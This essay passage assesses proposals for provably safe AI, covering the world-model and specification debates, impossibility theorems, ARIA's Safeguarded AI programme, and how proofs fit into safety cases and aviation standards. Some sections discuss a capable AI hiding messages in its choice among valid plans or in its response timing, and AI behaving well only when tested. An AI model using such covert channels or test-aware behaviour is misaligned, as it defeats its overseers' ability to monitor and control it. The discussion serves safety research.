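In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That is too harsh for dams and crosswinds, but the evidence so far favours Hatfield-Dodds in open-ended settings. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) advocates AI agents that learn world models a verifier can analyse, yet reports that current methods for verifying agents while they learn either assume an accurate model of the dangers, assume fully known dynamics, or don't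 scale to large domains. In open-ended settings, these assumptions "collapse". Ammann also limits the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots.

Ammann's boldest example is a test for dangerous viruses. A program would check whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, instead of simulating a human body. Ammann accepts that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. The test would miss sequences that do harm in another way, such as the gene for a toxin.

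Omohundro gives a different answer in the same discussion. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This seems much more feasible because the list is exact, but the claim is narrower than in the 2023 paper, where AI would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Biologists would decide what is safe, and the proof would ensure that nobody could bypass their decision.

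Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes about 315 million steps a year, so 99% safety over a year requires ε to be about 3 in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to observe the system for about 300 years without finding a single model error to confirm this. The formula is correct, but it makes the safety guarantee depend on a level of model reliability that nobody can confirm by testing.

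Proponents also reply that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so good world models must be possible. This seems to overlook how much more a guarantee requires of a model. An AI system needs only one working plan to cause a disaster, and it can correct that plan along the way, but a model that supports a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong, and people have to be able to check it.

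### Writing down what counts as harm

The AI system at the dam could satisfy its specification by releasing a flood onto the town downstream. Once somebody notices this, engineers can limit the flow, say to an amount that lowers the water by 0.7 metres an hour. But then even ordinary rain, which can add 0.8 metres an hour, can raise the level indefinitely, so no controller can satisfy both requirements. People have to decide how much risk of each kind of flood they will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation.

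Harm in general is much harder to specify than a water level. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may also stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. The level 4 specifications in the table use neural networks to recognise everyday concepts instead of defining them, but the proof then depends on how well the networks recognise those concepts, which brings back all the problems of perception.

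In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a reader who had worked on provable security in cryptography points out that cryptographers took decades to define and refine concepts that seem much simpler than the properties a safe society would need.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

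Supporters reply that people can inspect the relocated assumptions. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a person checking the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state their assumptions and regulators can challenge them. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit.

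Moving the problem is progress if what remains is short and people can judge it. Residents near the dam can argue about a limit of 10 metres or six hours of rain, whereas they couldn't judge a list of a billion network weights. But a world model detailed enough to predict whether a piece of advice will hurt someone would be enormous, and machines would have to learn much of it from data, so few people could meaningfully inspect it. Threat modelling isn't really a rival to this approach, since nobody can write a good world model without asking what could go wrong.

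Ammann also replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can just define states the system must not enter. If the system has a backup controller, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover.

### What the verifier can prove

Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable" to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that the proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the weights. The AI system may perform any computation, as long as it submits a plan or a program together with a proof.

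Such a proof is relatively easy to check. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says that checking it takes just 300 lines of Python. Tegmark also reports that AI produced formally verified code 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI systems have since found machine-checked proofs about famous open problems, so a shortage of proofs is becoming the proposal's smallest difficulty.

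Dickson accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero, when estimates are all that anyone can get. Ammann answers that there are several possibilities in between:

- A yes-or-no proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proved bound might show that the probability of a temperature above 15 degrees is at most 1%.
- A proof of convergence shows that an estimate approaches a correct bound as the computer keeps running.

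Convergence is much weaker than the other two. The verifier might report a risk of 1% today when the true figure is 30%, because it hasn't yet found the main way the system fails. Ammann concedes that nobody can trust such an estimate at any given moment. Dalrymple and colleagues still include such guarantees in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, but in their ranking a strong guarantee also requires a known limit on what the search has missed.

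Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues accept shorter periods and propose approving the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. At the dam, the verifier could check one hour at a time, provided that at the end of each hour, opening the gates would still prevent a flood.

This works when stopping is safe and the damage would show up quickly. If an AI system designs a drug or publishes software, the harm may come years later, and switching the system off will not undo it. A one-hour guarantee is worth little in such cases unless the model also predicts the long-term effects of what the system does in that hour.

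### Effects that bypass the gatekeeper

A plan can meet the specification and still contain a hidden message. If many schedules for the dam's gates are equally good, a capable AI system could use its choice among them to communicate with a person or another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the submitted solution is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

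Most tasks have many correct answers. If 1,024 schedules are acceptable, an AI system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, and a year of daily schedules can carry 3,650 bits, or about 450 characters of text. Ammann suggests that developers could limit how much information the answers can carry instead of requiring a unique answer, but nobody knows how much is safe. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one reader asks what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the uniqueness condition. Another points out that the time an AI system takes to answer can also carry information.

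The fourth premise also requires that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how anyone could know this, since the machine might contain a secret backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. That hardware also needs guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows.

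Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber have bet on whether proofs can cover even a simple physical device. One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro propose is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Readers immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether it would include using an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape.

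Goldhaber later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started, so the low estimate doesn't show that such a lock is impossible. Still, a lock has few parts, a clear purpose and well-known physics. If proofs about locks remain a proposal, proofs about drones in a crowded city are probably a long way off.

### Whether other methods would be enough

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very probably find a weakness and exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues make a more moderate case against relying on tests. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A future system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

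Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also use bridges to argue for quantitative guarantees. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate calculations, safety margins and inspections, so it is evidence for good models more than for proofs.

Hatfield-Dodds's most serious criticism is that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but argue for the work's importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Verifying a dam's controller, for example, would not stop a chatbot from manipulating its users.

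Ammann accepts part of this objection and replies that the approach is meant for AI that is too dangerous to interact with directly but can't yet discover new physics. People would contain such a system and use it for many separate, well-specified tasks. They would also use it to secure software, power grids and water supplies, so that a hostile person or AI could do less damage. This is a reasonable plan, but it doesn't support the claim that proofs are the only path. Developers would still need other methods for general-purpose assistants, or would have to keep them out of use.

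Competition is another obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies that insisted on proofs could lose to companies that didn't. Restricting AI to tools wouldn't last either, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Omohundro says an AI system without a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". That may be a good rule, but it protects people only if someone enforces it on everyone.

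The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio of methods that includes testing, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in the portfolio. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) treats proofs as a valuable layer of defence, but only one of several, because proofs don't close the specification gap.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

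Some critics argue that guarantees for advanced AI are mathematically impossible. They often rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it ever does something unsafe. If such a checker existed, it could also determine whether any harmless program Q eventually stops, because a new program that runs Q and then does something unsafe is unsafe exactly when Q stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine in general whether a program stops.

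In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI and concluded that nobody could ensure its safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers want to verify one program and can design it to be easy to verify. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs, but its designers could prevent that.

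A gatekeeper has an even easier task, because it can reject any plan that comes without a valid proof. It will reject some safe and useful plans. The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete and always gives an answer, but safety doesn't require completeness.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once:

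- It is safe, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an AGI, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their simplest proof uses a system A that always gives an answer or declines, and a program G that asks A whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A gives any other response, G stops at once. If A is safe, it can't answer yes, because that answer would be false. So G stops, and a human who assumes that A is safe can prove it, which means the human can solve a problem that A can't.

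The proof is correct, but its definition of "safety" does not concern preventing harm, and the problem A fails on is a puzzle about A itself. A system that declined to answer such puzzles could still run a dam or design a vaccine. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system could have all three properties under looser definitions that are still useful in practice.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit that more computing power can't overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here x records an input to an AI system, the system's output and a policy that the output should follow. Hasan proves that a sound verifier can't prove the statement "x complies with the policy and K(x) is greater than n" for any large enough n.

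If it could, a short program could go through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed number of digits plus enough to write down n, far fewer than n in total. So K(x) would be less than n, and the verifier would have proved something false.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases that comply with the policy doesn't follow from this. The theorem concerns proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, and the obstacle is proving that it is complex. For example, if the policy is "the output is always 'brake'" and the input is a camera image with a million random digits, a verifier can prove compliance by reading the output. It can't prove that the digits have no shorter description, but safety doesn't require that proof. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which a gatekeeper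 would require anyway.

None of these theorems shows that a system designed for verification must be unsafe or useless, but they also provide no evidence that anyone can build a powerful one. CSER warns that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice even if it is predictable in principle.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

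The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled this part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money.

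The cancellation mildly supports the third premise. The programme's leaders concluded that AI would soon be able to do much of the formal work, and progress in 2026 has supported that conclusion. The cancellation provides little evidence about the first two premises, because better theorem proving doesn't establish that a world model is true or that a specification captures the harm.

A new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), appeared in May 2026 with Ammann as director. It moves the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This weakens the original route to safety even if gatekeepers work, because a gatekeeper around one company's AI gives no protection from another company's AI that runs without one.

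The programme now puts cybersecurity first. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack that software. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall for the connections that power grids and water systems use.

The reason Ammann's thesis gives for the change is that AI is becoming better at cyberattacks and verified software has already withstood determined attackers. Critics could instead take the change as an admission that physical and social systems are too hard to model, but the programme still plans to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport. It has started where the assumptions are easiest to write down, and it expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions that people must audit carefully. That is close to what Hatfield-Dodds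 said in 2024.

The thesis also leaves open how much the tools depend on AI that is already fairly well behaved. A checker can reject an invalid proof from a hostile system, but it can't detect important omissions from a world model that the same system helped to write. If the new software survives the attacks, that will be good evidence for verified software but much weaker evidence that anyone can model a powerful AI system's effects on the world.

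## How a proof supports a safety case

Engineers who build reactors and aircraft usually treat a proof as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But supporters of guaranteed safe AI want proofs to provide most of the argument for safety.

### A small safety case

A claim is a statement that the engineers want others to accept, such as "the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle". Evidence is what they have measured, calculated or observed. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if all the evidence is genuine.

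A safety case starts with the events to be prevented and how often people would tolerate them. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show where the usual limit on catastrophic failures in airliners comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and no catastrophe should happen in the fleet's lifetime, then each of those 100 ways may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

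For a smaller example, take the radar network from earlier and let it receive the car's speed as well as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The top claim is that a car travelling at up to 14 metres per second does not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane. Four smaller claims support it (the figures are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network outputs "brake" for every reading from 0 to 30.5 metres and every speed from 0 to 14 metres per second | Certificates from two verifiers | Both verifiers have the same bug |
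| The car's computer gives the same output as the verified network | Bound on rounding errors, fingerprint of the network file | A mechanic installs a newer network |
| The radar's reading is within 0.5 metres of the true distance | Comparison with distances measured by tape | Mud on the radar |
| After the network outputs "brake", the car stops within 21 metres | Braking tests | Ice |

The radar takes 20 readings a second and the car covers at most 0.7 metres between them, so one reading arrives while the vehicle is between 29.3 and 30 metres away. That reading is at most 30.5, so the network outputs "brake", and the car stops with at least 8 metres to spare. The certificates support only one of the four claims, and the argument fails if any of the other three is false.

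Engineers then work through the defeaters. They can program the car's software not to start if the fingerprint of the network file is wrong. The software can also check the rate at which the measured distance shrinks against the wheel speed, and slow the car down when the two disagree, which would catch some of the errors that mud causes. Ice is harder, so the engineers might narrow the claim. On the icy road from earlier, a car at 30 kilometres per hour needs a little over 29 metres to stop, including the delays, so the claim still holds if the car keeps below that speed whenever the road may be icy. Any defeater they can't answer stays in the case as a doubt, and the case should also allow for defeaters nobody has thought of.

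### From a doubt to a failure rate

Littlewood and Rushby show how a probability can account for such doubts. They call a component "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. They avoid the word "correct" because people judge correctness against a specification, which may be wrong. A component with a valid proof can therefore still be imperfect, though the proof is evidence of perfection.

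Let a demand be an occasion on which the component has to act. Then

P(failure on a demand) = P(not perfect) × P(failure on a demand, if not perfect).

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the component is perfect, and believes that it would fail on one demand in 1,000 if it is imperfect. The probability of failure is then 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per demand. If the assessor knows nothing about how often an imperfect component would fail, that rate could be as high as 1, and the assessor can conclude only that the probability of failure is at most 1% per demand.

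Testing can limit the second number. If a component fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes 1,000 tests and then fails on the next demand is p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is never more than about 0.00037, because a component that fails often would probably have failed a test, and one that fails rarely will probably not fail on the next demand. Multiplying this by the 1% doubt about the component's perfection gives about 3.7 in a million. (Strictly, we must also divide by the probability of passing the tests, but that is at least 99%.) Showing a failure rate this low by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 800,000 trials. A probability and a confidence bound aren't quite the same thing, but the assessor needs far fewer tests if there are good grounds for being 99% sure of perfection and the tests are representative.

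A 99% chance that the component is perfect also means there is at most a 1% chance that it ever fails, however many demands it faces. By comparison, a component known only to have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand will almost certainly fail at least once in a million demands.

Most neural networks can't benefit from this reasoning. As Littlewood and Rushby point out, a single failure in the final tests disproves a claim of perfection. An image classifier that mislabels 8% of its test images is imperfect, so the doubt about its perfection is 100% and the formula adds nothing to ordinary testing. The reasoning suits small networks that take physical measurements as inputs, and the simple monitors and backup controllers that engineers put around large networks.

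### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

Littlewood's interest in the problem came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and one might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

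Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can make the reactor safe, so the system fails only if both fail. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, and they prove that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

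Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work for two ordinary channels, but it works here because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand, and learning that it has one doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a particular demand.

This independence holds when pA and pB are known. In practice assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may depend on each other. If A fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, assessors should also become less confident in B, whose developers may have misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults that affect both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is such a fault. With PA and PB for the assessors' estimates, the bound becomes

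P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + PA × PB.

They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB plausible and conservative, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a very thorough proof reduced PB to 10⁻⁴, the lowest value they consider credible, the product PA × PB would fall by a factor of 100. The total would only roughly halve, because C wouldn't change. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends claiming no value below 10⁻⁵ for such shared faults, so a better proof about B can't bring the total below that.

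*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) follows up this result. Littlewood and Rushby describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't assume the estimates are independent, and sum it up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, we can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But we know nothing about the remaining 15%. If the system always failed in that case, its overall probability of failure would be 15%, so anyone citing the 10⁻⁸ figure needs to give the 85% confidence with it.

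A car could use the same arrangement, with a large camera network as A and the verified radar network as B. With a PA of 10⁻³ and a 1% doubt about B, the product would be 10⁻⁵. If B got its distances from A's camera, dirt on the lens could disable both, and the assessor would have to include that probability in C.

Two channels also cause more false alarms, because either can act when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs money, but unnecessary emergency braking can cause a crash with the car behind. Littlewood and Rushby count these failures separately. A network that always outputs "brake" has the property in the table, so the engineers would also need to prove, for example, that the network does not output "brake" when the reading is above 35 metres.

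### Which doubts a proof removes

With invented figures, an assessor's doubts about the radar case might change like this when the certificates arrive:

| Doubt | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The network violates the property for some input | 5% | 0.1% |
| The running network differs from the verified one in a way that matters | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The property is the wrong one | 1% | 1% |
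| The radar or the brakes are worse than assumed | 1% | 1% |
| Total, at most | 7.5% | 2.6% |

The remaining 0.1% in the top row covers the possibility that both verifiers are wrong. The proof has removed about two thirds of the total doubt. A better proof of the same property could remove at most that 0.1%, so the engineers should now work on the radar, the brakes and the wording of the property.

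Wrong requirements can make several well-built components ineffective at once. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one that seemed healthier could not send its commands. A separate device also measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning system ignored that alarm unless both computers had failed.

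Littlewood and Rushby attribute the emergency to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements for more than one component. A proof that each component met its requirements would not have helped. They recommend that monitors check properties from the safety case for the whole system, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm even though nobody had foreseen this fault.

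There is more reason to doubt the property when the same people also write the model of the world. Suppose the radar sits on the car's roof, two metres behind the front bumper, and the team forgets this. The property, the braking equations and the tape measurements all use distance from the radar, so they agree with each other, but the car stops two metres closer to the obstacle than the safety case claims. The 8-metre margin would cover this particular mistake. An outsider would probably notice it if they wrote the property from the requirement alone or measured from the bumper.

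When one team writes both, agreement between the two is hardly any evidence that either is right. In the formula for two channels, a shared misunderstanding is part of C, so it counts in full instead of being multiplied by another small number. Having separate teams write them can reduce C, but not to zero.

### What aviation regulators want to see

Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that certifying a network's decisions is only part of safety assurance, which also needs regulated processes and accountable people. In European aviation, the detailed rules for AI are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says the proposal is meant to support the use of AI while keeping aviation as safe as it is now. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that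 EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA has been publishing guidance as concept papers. It opened the latest draft for ten weeks of consultation in June 2026. EASA says the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules.

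In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects. Developers have to define the system's requirements and the conditions in which it may operate, and show that the training data are representative and correctly labelled. They also have to test the system's robustness, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor performance in service. EASA suggests asking whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The paper doesn't mention formal proof. A certificate could count as evidence of robustness, but a developer with nothing else would lack most of the evidence EASA expects.

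One of the paper's principles, about AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, could matter for proofs that AI writes. If a tool's output is fully and independently verified, the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that people can rely on it. An AI system that writes proofs seems to fit this description well if a separate program checks every proof, though the checker would still need scrutiny.

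EASA examined formal methods more directly in ForMuLA, a joint study with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. According to EASA, the study found that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several objectives in EASA's guidance. It does not recommend a particular tool, and it concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks. In its slides, Collins Aerospace (2023) goes a little further and calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives, meaning that developers can expect to use them to show that they meet those objectives. Collins also lists becoming a technology leader in the area among its goals, so EASA's more cautious wording is the better guide.

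The study's example was a network that estimates how much longer the bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, and the network does not steer anything. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) shows what such proofs look like. It turns two requirements for an estimator of this kind into mathematical properties:

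- Stability: small changes in the input must not change the estimate by much.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the right direction. For example, it should not rise when the signs of wear increase.

Both requirements are sensible, and engineers can state them without defining what a worn bearing looks like in the data. But meeting them doesn't make the estimate accurate, since an estimator that always predicted 500 hours would meet both. Checking whether 500 hours is right requires data from bearings run until they failed.

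EASA's other research has concentrated on this kind of question. In the MLEAP project, EASA and its partners investigated how to show that data are representative, that a network will perform well on new data, and that it is robust.

### The aviation standard for machine learning

Regulators often rely on standards that industry committees write. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one, are preparing ARP6983 / ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems with machine learning. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with publication now due on 31 December.

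According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft at that time applied only to networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. Developers still had to carry out the usual hazard assessment, which gives each component a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They couldn't use the standard for components at level A or B.

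A network whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft is outside the scope of the first edition, however strong its certificates are. Designers may be able to bring it within scope by adding an independent monitor, so that a wrong output no longer leads directly to catastrophe. This would be close to the design Littlewood and Rushby analyse, and the proof would then be about the monitor.

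The slides don't mention formal proof either. They describe a performance-based approach to safety, with thresholds and acceptable error rates, along with requirements for data quality and the development process. A proved bound on a network's error could help a developer show that the network stays within a threshold, but the threshold has to come from assessing the whole system.

American agencies are sponsoring similar research. NASA (2024) compiled the evidence that developers need for learned components in aircraft. For the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE studied a system that uses AI to line up an aircraft with the runway. They based their safety argument on the Overarching Properties, a scheme that separates whether the specification captures what people want from whether the system meets it. A proof can establish much of the second, but the first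 needs other evidence.

### Cars and other products

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, deals with proofs most directly because it covers how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A developer who follows it can make a well-documented claim about robustness, but needs other evidence that robustness is the right property and that the network will receive the expected inputs in use.

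In ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, verification is one part of a life cycle that also includes safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring of vehicles on the road. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a complete safety case and leaves the choice of verification methods largely to the developer. Under either document, a proof about a braking network would support one claim in the safety case, as in the radar example, and the developer would need separate evidence about the sensors, the brakes and the roads.

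### Whether an approved product has relied on such a proof

In their public accounts, EASA and the standards committee don't name any approved product whose safety case used a proof about a neural network. The bearing estimator was a demonstration, and the runway alignment system was a research example.

Such a product may still exist. EASA says developers are already applying its first two concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. EASA doesn't say whether any of these projects include a proof about a network. For now, a developer who wants to rely on such a proof can cite EASA's study as support for the method, but can't cite an approved product as a precedent.
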